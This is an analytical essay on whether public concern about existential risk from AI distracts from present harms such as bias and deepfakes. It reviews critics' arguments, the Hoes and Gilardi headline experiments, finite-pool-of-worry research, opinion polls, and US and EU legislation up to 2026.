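Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses companies of steering regulation towards future systems and away from the products they already sell. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Kayser-Bril notes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von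 der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but events would have happened in the same order if ChatGPT had alarmed politicians, and companies had then lobbied against the Act because of its cost. Lobbying records would be better evidence, since they might show a company asking for rules on future systems while opposing rules on present ones, or clauses on discrimination being dropped from a draft law as clauses on catastrophe were added.

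Critics also disagree about what the companies want. The Conversation reported in 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested licences for those trusted to train AI, and that the head of a rival company called licences a "kinda moat", meaning a barrier to competitors. A strict licence would keep small firms out of the market, while voluntary rules would constrain nobody. Either could suit a large company, so a critic should say which one the company wanted.

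Talk of extinction may also change whose views are heard. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the debate about its ethics. Müller and Spielkamp describe a fellowship as one route to influence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, ran the fellowship, which placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

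If this mechanism were at work, people who study discrimination would lose places at hearings and space in newspapers, especially when extinction was on the agenda. Some of the critics' evidence concerns a problem that predates the alarm about extinction. Jecker and colleagues cite a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found none from Africa or South America, but the review dates from 2019, four years before the alarm reached a mass audience. Richards and colleagues point out that leading AI ethics researchers did not sign the pause letter or the statement on extinction. The organizers may have ignored these researchers, or the researchers may have disagreed with the two texts.

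The last mechanism is competition for money and talent. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after a "shallow investigation" of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already publicly raised the alarm. That is a thin basis for so much spending, but it doesn't show that anyone took the money from work on present harms.

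To show that existential risk distracts from present harms, a critic would have to find funders who cut grants for present harms as they raised grants for existential risk, or researchers who left the first field for the second. A donor who supports AI safety might never have paid for research on biased software. In effective altruism, the money would more likely have gone to fighting malaria. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, asks "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" If donors do reason like that, they are diverting money from poor people at risk of malaria, and not necessarily from people harmed by AI.

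Job cuts are also ambiguous evidence that existential risk distracts from present harms. An essay in Undark observes that technology companies have laid off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff, and that the stock market rewarded them. Its explanation is that shareholders dislike spending money to reduce harm, which they would dislike even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

### Testing the premises

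Swoboda and colleagues published the most systematic reply to the distraction argument in the journal Ethics and Information Technology in March 2026. They reconstruct it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
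2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask three questions about each effect.

| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
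|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. The money could help with both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate the policy debate | In part. Academics and campaigners speak too | Probably not. Executives already had money and power | Self-regulation could, but companies in many industries want it |
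| Companies talk about future risks | Little evidence. They also respond to present scandals | Doubtful | To some extent, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Little evidence. California passed laws on deepfakes | No. Its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

The reconstruction makes the argument easier to refute than it needs to be. Its first premise is false if any one of the four effects is missing, but a critic could base an argument on a single effect. Competition for attention and resources, which is central to the version by Richards and colleagues, comes up only in the discussion of the second premise.

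Some replies to the first premise are strong. ChatGPT probably did more to excite investors than any warning about extinction. Some warnings also concern people using fairly ordinary AI to help make biological weapons, rather than an all-powerful machine that every nation must race to build, so they do little to promote the technology.

A weaker reply, from Swoboda and colleagues, is that tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks, so executives don't need talk of extinction to gain influence. Kayser-Bril starts from the same history and reaches the opposite conclusion. Tobacco companies met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Even the nuclear industry has always minimized the danger of its reactors. AI executives who say their own product could end civilization are therefore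 doing something unusual that needs an explanation. They may be sincere, or they may have found a new strategy, and we can't tell which from the tobacco comparison.

Swoboda and colleagues give two examples to show that companies don't hide behind future risks. The first is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. But a company could speak freely about a vague future catastrophe and still silence employees who know about specific problems today, which is much what the critics suspect. The second is Google, whose chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that Google will fix an embarrassing fault, but not that it would welcome a law against such faults.

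Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on legislation is now out of date. They found no sign that politicians were saving regulation for future systems, but in September 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence. Their proposal supports the claim that some legislators now focus on future AI, though Sanders also campaigns on jobs, privacy and children's well-being. The California veto is weaker evidence than it seems, because the legislature spent time passing the bill before the governor rejected it.

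Swoboda and colleagues also defend the British government's focus on existential risk at its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They say international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. But discrimination by AI can also cross borders, so an international summit would be a reasonable place to discuss it. Jecker and colleagues report that the risk of discriminatory results is particularly high when poorer countries use algorithms developed in richer ones.

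Swoboda and colleagues are most careful in their reply to the second premise. They argue that attention to one AI risk may increase attention to others, so the total need not stay fixed, but they accept that there can be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk, so someone who worries only about extinction might not fund it. They conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported. This is fair given the evidence they consider, but it doesn't prove that no distraction occurs.

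Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter and therefore has an interest in the result. Some critics also have an interest, including Hanna, whose institute studies the harms she thinks deserve more attention. These affiliations don't make either side's argument wrong, but they give readers good reason to check how each side chose its examples.

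### When the stakes decide everything

Some people reason about extinction in a way that would require them to neglect present harms, not just distract them from those harms. Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two projects. One would free 1,000 people whom faulty software has sent to prison, and the other would cut the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. If the foundation counts only people alive today, the second project saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation, so freeing the prisoners comes first. If the foundation uses Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, and like him gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, the second project saves 10³⁸ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, the foundation should leave the prisoners in jail, and should also turn down every other group with a present grievance for as long as anyone can propose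 a tiny reduction in the risk.

Richards and colleagues describe the same problem in Pascal's original argument. Someone who took the Wager at face value would do best to become a monk and think only about getting into heaven, leaving family, community and politics to others. Müller and Spielkamp make the charge against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or even the overriding one. They say it can't treat present harms as comparably important, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

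This is right about fanatics but wrong about many other people who fear superintelligence. In Jones's model, for example, which mainly considers the welfare of people alive now, the best amount to spend on AI risk is zero when the danger is low enough. Someone who reasons this way can turn to other problems once they run out of good ways to reduce the risk.

Even a fanatic has some reason to care about present harms. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. If the future is worth 10⁵² lives, even a minuscule chance of this matters enormously, so a fanatic might fund work against disinformation. But the people harmed by disinformation would count for almost nothing in that decision, and the fanatic would abandon the work as soon as another project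 looked slightly better for humanity's survival.

It is hard to tell how many people reason this way. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism supports moving resources from present concerns such as global poverty to preventing existential risk. But a person could recommend the same move without being fanatical, because they think the risk is high and easy to reduce. Richards and colleagues doubt that most AI researchers accept Pascal's reasoning, because most don't want governments to halt all AI research or bomb data centres. If so, the charge that these researchers' reasoning would deprive present causes of resources is much weaker.

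Müller and Spielkamp also raise a broader objection. Anyone who decides by adding up expected benefits, fanatical or not, may conclude that saving enough lives outweighs an unjust imprisonment. People who think rights can't be traded in this way will reject the calculation even when the probabilities are high and well supported.

### Which concern is the distraction?

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who came to think that arguing about distraction was mostly a mistake. He thinks the disagreement is really about how large each risk is. Hardly anyone would call a hearing about AI killing everyone a distraction if people agreed that the chance of it happening within a few decades was more than 10%, and hardly anyone would defend the hearing if they agreed that the chance was minuscule.

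This explains why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments, but even if they agreed on the size of the risks, they could still disagree about where to spend more time and money. An hour spent on a small, neglected harm may achieve more than the thousandth hour spent on a greater danger. Companies can also use a real danger to draw attention away from harms they cause. For example, a factory owner might warn the town council about a flood so that inspectors forget about the factory's unguarded machines. The town may well need a flood wall, but the owner should still have to guard the machines.

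Some people reverse the accusation and say that present harms distract from extinction. Price and Connelly accused *Nature*'s editors of a serious failure of judgement for telling people to stop discussing a possible catastrophe without considering what would happen if the editors were wrong. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a post that collects replies to the distraction argument, adds that extinction would affect everyone, that preparing for it would take more effort, and that laws already cover current harms while few regulations deal with threats to humanity's survival. It concedes that people have limited attention to give to AI.

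If attention is so scarce that existential risk distracts from present harms, it is just as reasonable to complain that present harms distract from existential risk. Supporters of that complaint would need the same kind of evidence, showing that hearings on deepfakes or biased hiring had displaced work on loss of control. The claim that existing laws already cover present harms is only partly persuasive. Fraud and many kinds of discrimination are illegal whether or not a computer is involved, but a tenant rejected by an algorithm may never find out why, and can't easily use a law against discrimination without knowing that it happened.

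## Experiments on whether one fear displaces another

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran an experiment three times with a total of 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned some participants to read headlines about extinction. Those headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms.

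### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out the best-looking results afterwards.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, along with the opening text of each story. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

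Everyone then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter. In the second experiment, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both on scales from 1 to 10. In the third, they asked all three questions, with the capability question on both scales.

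The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The P value in brackets, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, indicates how easily chance alone could produce the difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
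| The same, on the longer scale (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (P = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| The same, on the longer scale (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

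The headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results for present harms were also increases, though only the one in the first experiment was clearly more than chance.

The seventh result is a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, the largest change in the table. A critic could fairly read this as distraction, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the fall just misses the usual threshold for significance, and in the third experiment the same rating rose slightly. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every present harm on the list, instead of one chosen at random. It was not an exact repeat, though, because half the people in the second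 experiment were British. The gap between the two results is also probably too large for chance alone to explain.

People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. They are unlikely to have thought that misinformation would do as much damage as a catastrophe for all humanity. The impact scale probably measures something vaguer than the amount of damage, such as how much an issue matters to the person answering, so we can't learn much from either the fall of 0.42 or the later rise.

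### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair description of these results. Their title makes the stronger claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, but failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. The published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the third experiment's estimate for impact, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. That is good evidence against a large effect from reading five headlines once. It doesn't rule out a small effect, which might build up over months of alarming news or wear off within a day.

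The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace any other story, as they might on a front page. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would come closer to an editor's choice between the two kinds of story.

Rating scales also let participants score their worry about both extinction and deepfakes at ten out of ten, whereas legislators have to divide their time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes by impact and to say whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and they added questions about AI policy in the second experiment. These measures are closer to political choices than ratings are, but the main article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

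In a stricter test, researchers might show some people a front page where a story about extinction replaces one about faulty police software. They could then give everyone £10 to divide between an AI safety charity and one that helps people harmed by AI. They could also repeat the exposure for several weeks, which would be more like following the news.

The experiments also don't settle whether present harms distract people from extinction. Someone who reads every day about biased software may come to dismiss extinction as a fantasy, even if alarm about extinction never makes anyone care less about bias. One group read only about present harms, so the data could help answer this question, but the article's text doesn't give the relevant coefficients.

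Hoes described the result more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether institutions neglect present harms when they decide what to fund or regulate.

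### The finite pool of worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one concern grows, others shrink. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, building on work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer on limited resources for coping with losses. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review several studies that seemed to support the hypothesis. For example, Argentine farmers who were more concerned about climate change were less concerned about politics, and concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008.

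The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test, because it gave almost everyone a new and serious worry at the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, 2021). On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

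People did talk about climate change less, however. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets sent from the United Kingdom in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% from March to August 2020. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) likewise found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

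This partly supports critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because much of their complaint is about attention. But some topics gained attention during the pandemic. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early report on the same research, Sisco and colleagues analysed 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 took up more of the discussion, climate change and terrorism took up less, but unemployment and the economy took up more. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so discussion of one led to discussion of the other. Extinction and biased software are both AI topics, so attention to one may likewise increase attention to the other instead of displacing it.

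The finite pool hypothesis also usually predicts the opposite of what these critics fear. In its standard form, worry about an immediate threat reduces worry about a distant one, so someone who loses a job might worry less about sea levels. Applied to AI, this would mean that deepfakes and lay-offs reduce people's fear of extinction, whereas the distraction argument requires fear of a hypothetical disaster to reduce concern about harms people can already see.

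Other tests have given mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report that concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. They also describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. In another experiment, the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. The result from Genschel and colleagues favors the distraction argument most, because it concerns support for policies, which could fall even if people were as worried as before.

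Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 adults in Ukraine by telephone in the autumn of 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, about 56% were highly worried about bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported the least effect. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. If worry were a fixed quantity, the people hardest hit by the war should have worried less about the weather. But the survey can't show that the war caused the extra worry, because each person answered only once and people who choose the highest score on one question may tend to do so on the next.

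### Polls on extinction, jobs and misuse

Many Americans now fear that AI could threaten humanity, and other fears about AI remain widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey published on 30 September, after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. In it, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March.

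Other polls show how opinion has changed over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports Pew Research Center figures on jobs, and Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good.

| Opinion | Earlier figure | 2026 |
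|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Americans who think AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |

Fear for jobs has therefore grown during a period when liberals' fear of extinction also grew. This counts against the claim that one fear displaces the other, though fear for jobs might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Job losses are also an imperfect example of a present harm, because Pew asked about the next 20 years, so many of the people who gave this answer were making a forecast, like those who fear extinction.

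People's answers also depend on whether the pollster supplies a list. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears that 330 Americans described in their own words. They mentioned lost jobs 144 times, misinformation 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, bias 26 times and loss of privacy 17 times. So the public does not always put present harms first, since loss of control came up much more often than bias and privacy, which are among the harms that critics most want to discuss.

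Campaigners have tested which of these fears would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in the headline experiments. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

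The test doesn't measure displacement, because a message that doesn't appeal to voters could still take up a legislator's time. But it suggests that in late 2025 the public was not more sympathetic to fear of extinction than to competing concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides that families linked to chatbots.

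Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, to build support for rules that would reduce AI's dangers in general. A campaigner who followed this advice out of fear of extinction would draw more attention to present harms. People harmed by AI might still object if campaigners stopped talking about those harms once they had the law they wanted.

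### Why the two fears go together

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 Americans in which people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. This points away from the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar in an experiment where 14,239 people in seven countries chose between imaginary sets of rules for AI. People who considered AI risky put more emphasis on safety over innovation, and the overall preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare.

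This pattern could arise even if fear of extinction did reduce concern about present harms. Imagine 50 anxious people and 50 calm ones. Without any fear of extinction, the anxious people would rate their concern about present harms at 9 out of 10, and the calm ones would rate it at 5. Suppose that fearing extinction lowers anybody's rating by one point, and that anxious people are more likely to fear extinction. The numbers, which are invented, would then look like this:

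| | Fear extinction | Don't fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | 40 people, rating 8 | 10 people, rating 9 |
| Calm people | 10 people, rating 4 | 40 people, rating 5 |
| Average rating of present harms | 7.2 | 5.8 |

A pollster would find that people who fear extinction are more concerned about present harms than people who don't (7.2 versus 5.8), even though the fear has reduced that concern in everyone who has it.

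Some people seem to worry more than others about nearly everything. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons and an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, while 17% were not that concerned about any. Using AI may also make people more worried about both extinction and present harms. In the same survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users also have more chances to see AI's mistakes and fakes.

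Comparing people of the same age, sex and politics, as pollsters often do to try to deal with this problem, would help little here. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies how people reason, asked about 16 concerns, and its statistical model, based mainly on demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were. People who match on all these traits can still differ greatly in temperament or in how much they trust technology companies.

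Following the same people over time is better, because each person's temperament stays roughly the same. Sisco and colleagues did this during the pandemic and found that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. This method still can't rule out an outside event that raises both fears. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, could have made a person more afraid of both hackers and extinction, without either fear causing the other.

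Comparing liberals with conservatives is another way to look for displacement. Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If that fear displaced others, liberals' concern about bias and privacy should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same period. A pollster who asked both groups about those harms in 2023 and again in 2026 could check, though liberals may have changed their minds about AI for other reasons. A YouGov survey from March 2026 covers only one point in time and concerns technology in general. In it, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be concerned about a technology ending the human race, by 46% to 37%, and large majorities of both were concerned about misinformation and privacy.

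## What happened to law, money and research

The headline experiments measured individuals' worries, so they can't settle whether institutions gave up one concern for the other.

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald made the first attempt to find out whether concern about extinction takes attention or money from present harms, in a blog post that Swoboda and colleagues later relied on. He complained that people on both sides had given answers without looking for evidence. He looked at five kinds: new policies, internet searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organizations, and the history of environmentalism. He considered each kind weak on its own, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe this had not yet happened. He also disclosed that he works on AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their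 critics.

### Searches and followers

Public interest in existential risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023. Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how this affected interest in 14 other topics, including present harms and the people and organizations that work on them. ChatGPT led people to search more for everything to do with AI, so his model controlled for general interest in AI. It estimated whether, at a given level of that interest, more searches about extinction went with more or fewer searches about each of the other topics.

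The model's results are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. These changes are modest, since a rise of 0.3 would take a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. For most topics, the estimate was too close to zero to show an effect. Grunewald names copyright as the one possible exception to his finding of no harm, but his results also show a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that only just excludes zero.

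Grunewald admits that his model probably leaves out things that affect both kinds of search, such as a Senate hearing on both extinction and bias. Copyright is also a poor test, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The largest increase was in searches for Emily Bender, and she, Whittaker and Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the alarm. This may be because journalists reporting on Hinton's warning also wanted to quote someone who disagreed with him. But a reader who looks up Bender because of this dispute may never read about wrongful arrests, so the critics' fame is only indirect evidence of attention to present harms.

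Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism is also inconclusive. Climate change campaigns might be expected to have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Over the past decade, people's exposure to outdoor pollution has fallen in richer countries but stayed very high in poorer ones. As Grunewald notes, deaths could have fallen even if climate change had been a distraction, because they might have fallen faster without the distraction.

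### Laws on present harms and on catastrophe

Grunewald gave most weight to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini, who had warned that hypothetical harms would divert legislators' attention, called it "quite comprehensive". But the order came only five months after the statement on extinction, which was too soon to show how lawmakers would behave in the longer run, and three years later there is much more evidence.

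| Measure | Main target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on deepfakes | Present harms | 67 new laws in 2025 |
| US state laws on companion chatbots | Present harms | Two states in 2025, 14 more laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Present harms | Passed in 2024, repealed in 2026 before it took effect |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | Present harms | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
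| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | Mostly present harms | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or later |
| US state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems | Catastrophic risk | California and New York in 2025, Illinois in 2026 |
| US federal bill to ban superintelligence | Existential risk | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |

Far more new laws address present harms than catastrophic risks. According to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, a review by the policy tracker MultiState, state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 99 in 2024. (Other trackers count 150 or 159 for 2025.) Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classifies 2.9% of bills under frontier and foundation models and 5.4% under AI safety, compared with 11.7% under automated or high-risk decisions and 9.6% under employment.

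The number of laws does not show how much they protect people. Only 28 of the 144 laws placed duties on private companies, and most of those applied to a single industry or use. The Illinois law, which requires annual outside audits of frontier models, may impose more on a developer than a dozen laws on deepfakes.

The order in which states acted is more informative. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, reports that California and New York passed the first laws on frontier models in 2025. They also passed the first laws on companion chatbots that year. If frontier bills had used up their legislatures' time, these states should have been slower than others to act on chatbots. But both may simply have unusually active legislatures.

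Congress could still override some state laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill on frontier models. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) explains that the bill would override certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave most other state AI laws alone. If so, state laws on frontier models would be most at risk, since most laws on present harms govern how people use AI.

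### Why protection against bias lost ground

Babwah Brennen describes 2026 as the year of a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms that critics most often say people neglect. The main example is Colorado, which in May 2024 became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and would have required companies to assess them for discrimination and manage the risk.

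Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced the law. Technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates had criticized it from the start, and legislators had delayed it once. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing among other things that the law forced companies to take account of race and sex. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions.

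Extinction risk played no part in these events. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), opponents argued that the law was unworkable, would hold back innovation and would burden small companies. In December 2025, President Trump had issued an executive order that named the Colorado law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also listed subjects that should be left to the states, including children's safety, which may help explain why chatbot laws spread while discrimination laws did not.

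While the Trump administration was attacking laws against discrimination, it also adopted a voluntary safety standard for frontier models and, Babwah Brennen reports, restricted or delayed the release of some of them on national security grounds. Critics could say this is the exchange they feared. It is the most worrying pattern in the recent record, because one concern rose as the other fell within the same government. But the administration's stated objections to discrimination laws concern race, sex and competitiveness, and it would have had the same objections if nobody had warned about superintelligence. Officials may find it easier to drop protections against bias when they can point to their work on other dangers, but showing this would require evidence from inside the government.

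The European Union also delayed protection against bias. Its AI Act places duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, lending, education and policing. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties by 16 months, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. The law's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the law was discussed in terms of simplification and Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act places too heavy a burden on companies and that the amendments hardly change it.

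The timing gives critics some support. The Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, began on schedule in August 2026, while the rules for recruitment software were delayed. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council and the Parliament added it later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so the newer part of the law became enforceable before the older one. But the duties that Legal 500 lists for these companies are to keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and summarize their training data, and none of these is mainly a precaution against extinction.

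The same amending law also strengthened some protections. The ban on nudification apps was not in the Commission's text, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) credits it to the European Parliament. It carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The amendments also let more developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. European legislators therefore continued to address some present harms, acting quickly against one that hardly anyone defends while delaying rules that would have cost many companies money.

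### The agenda at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 is the clearest case of one subject taking another's place, because a two-day meeting has a fixed number of hours and seats. The organizers chose to concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and on loss of control, according to the UK government's introduction for the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Only one of the four sessions on risks in the government's programme dealt with bias, elections, crime, online safety and inequality.

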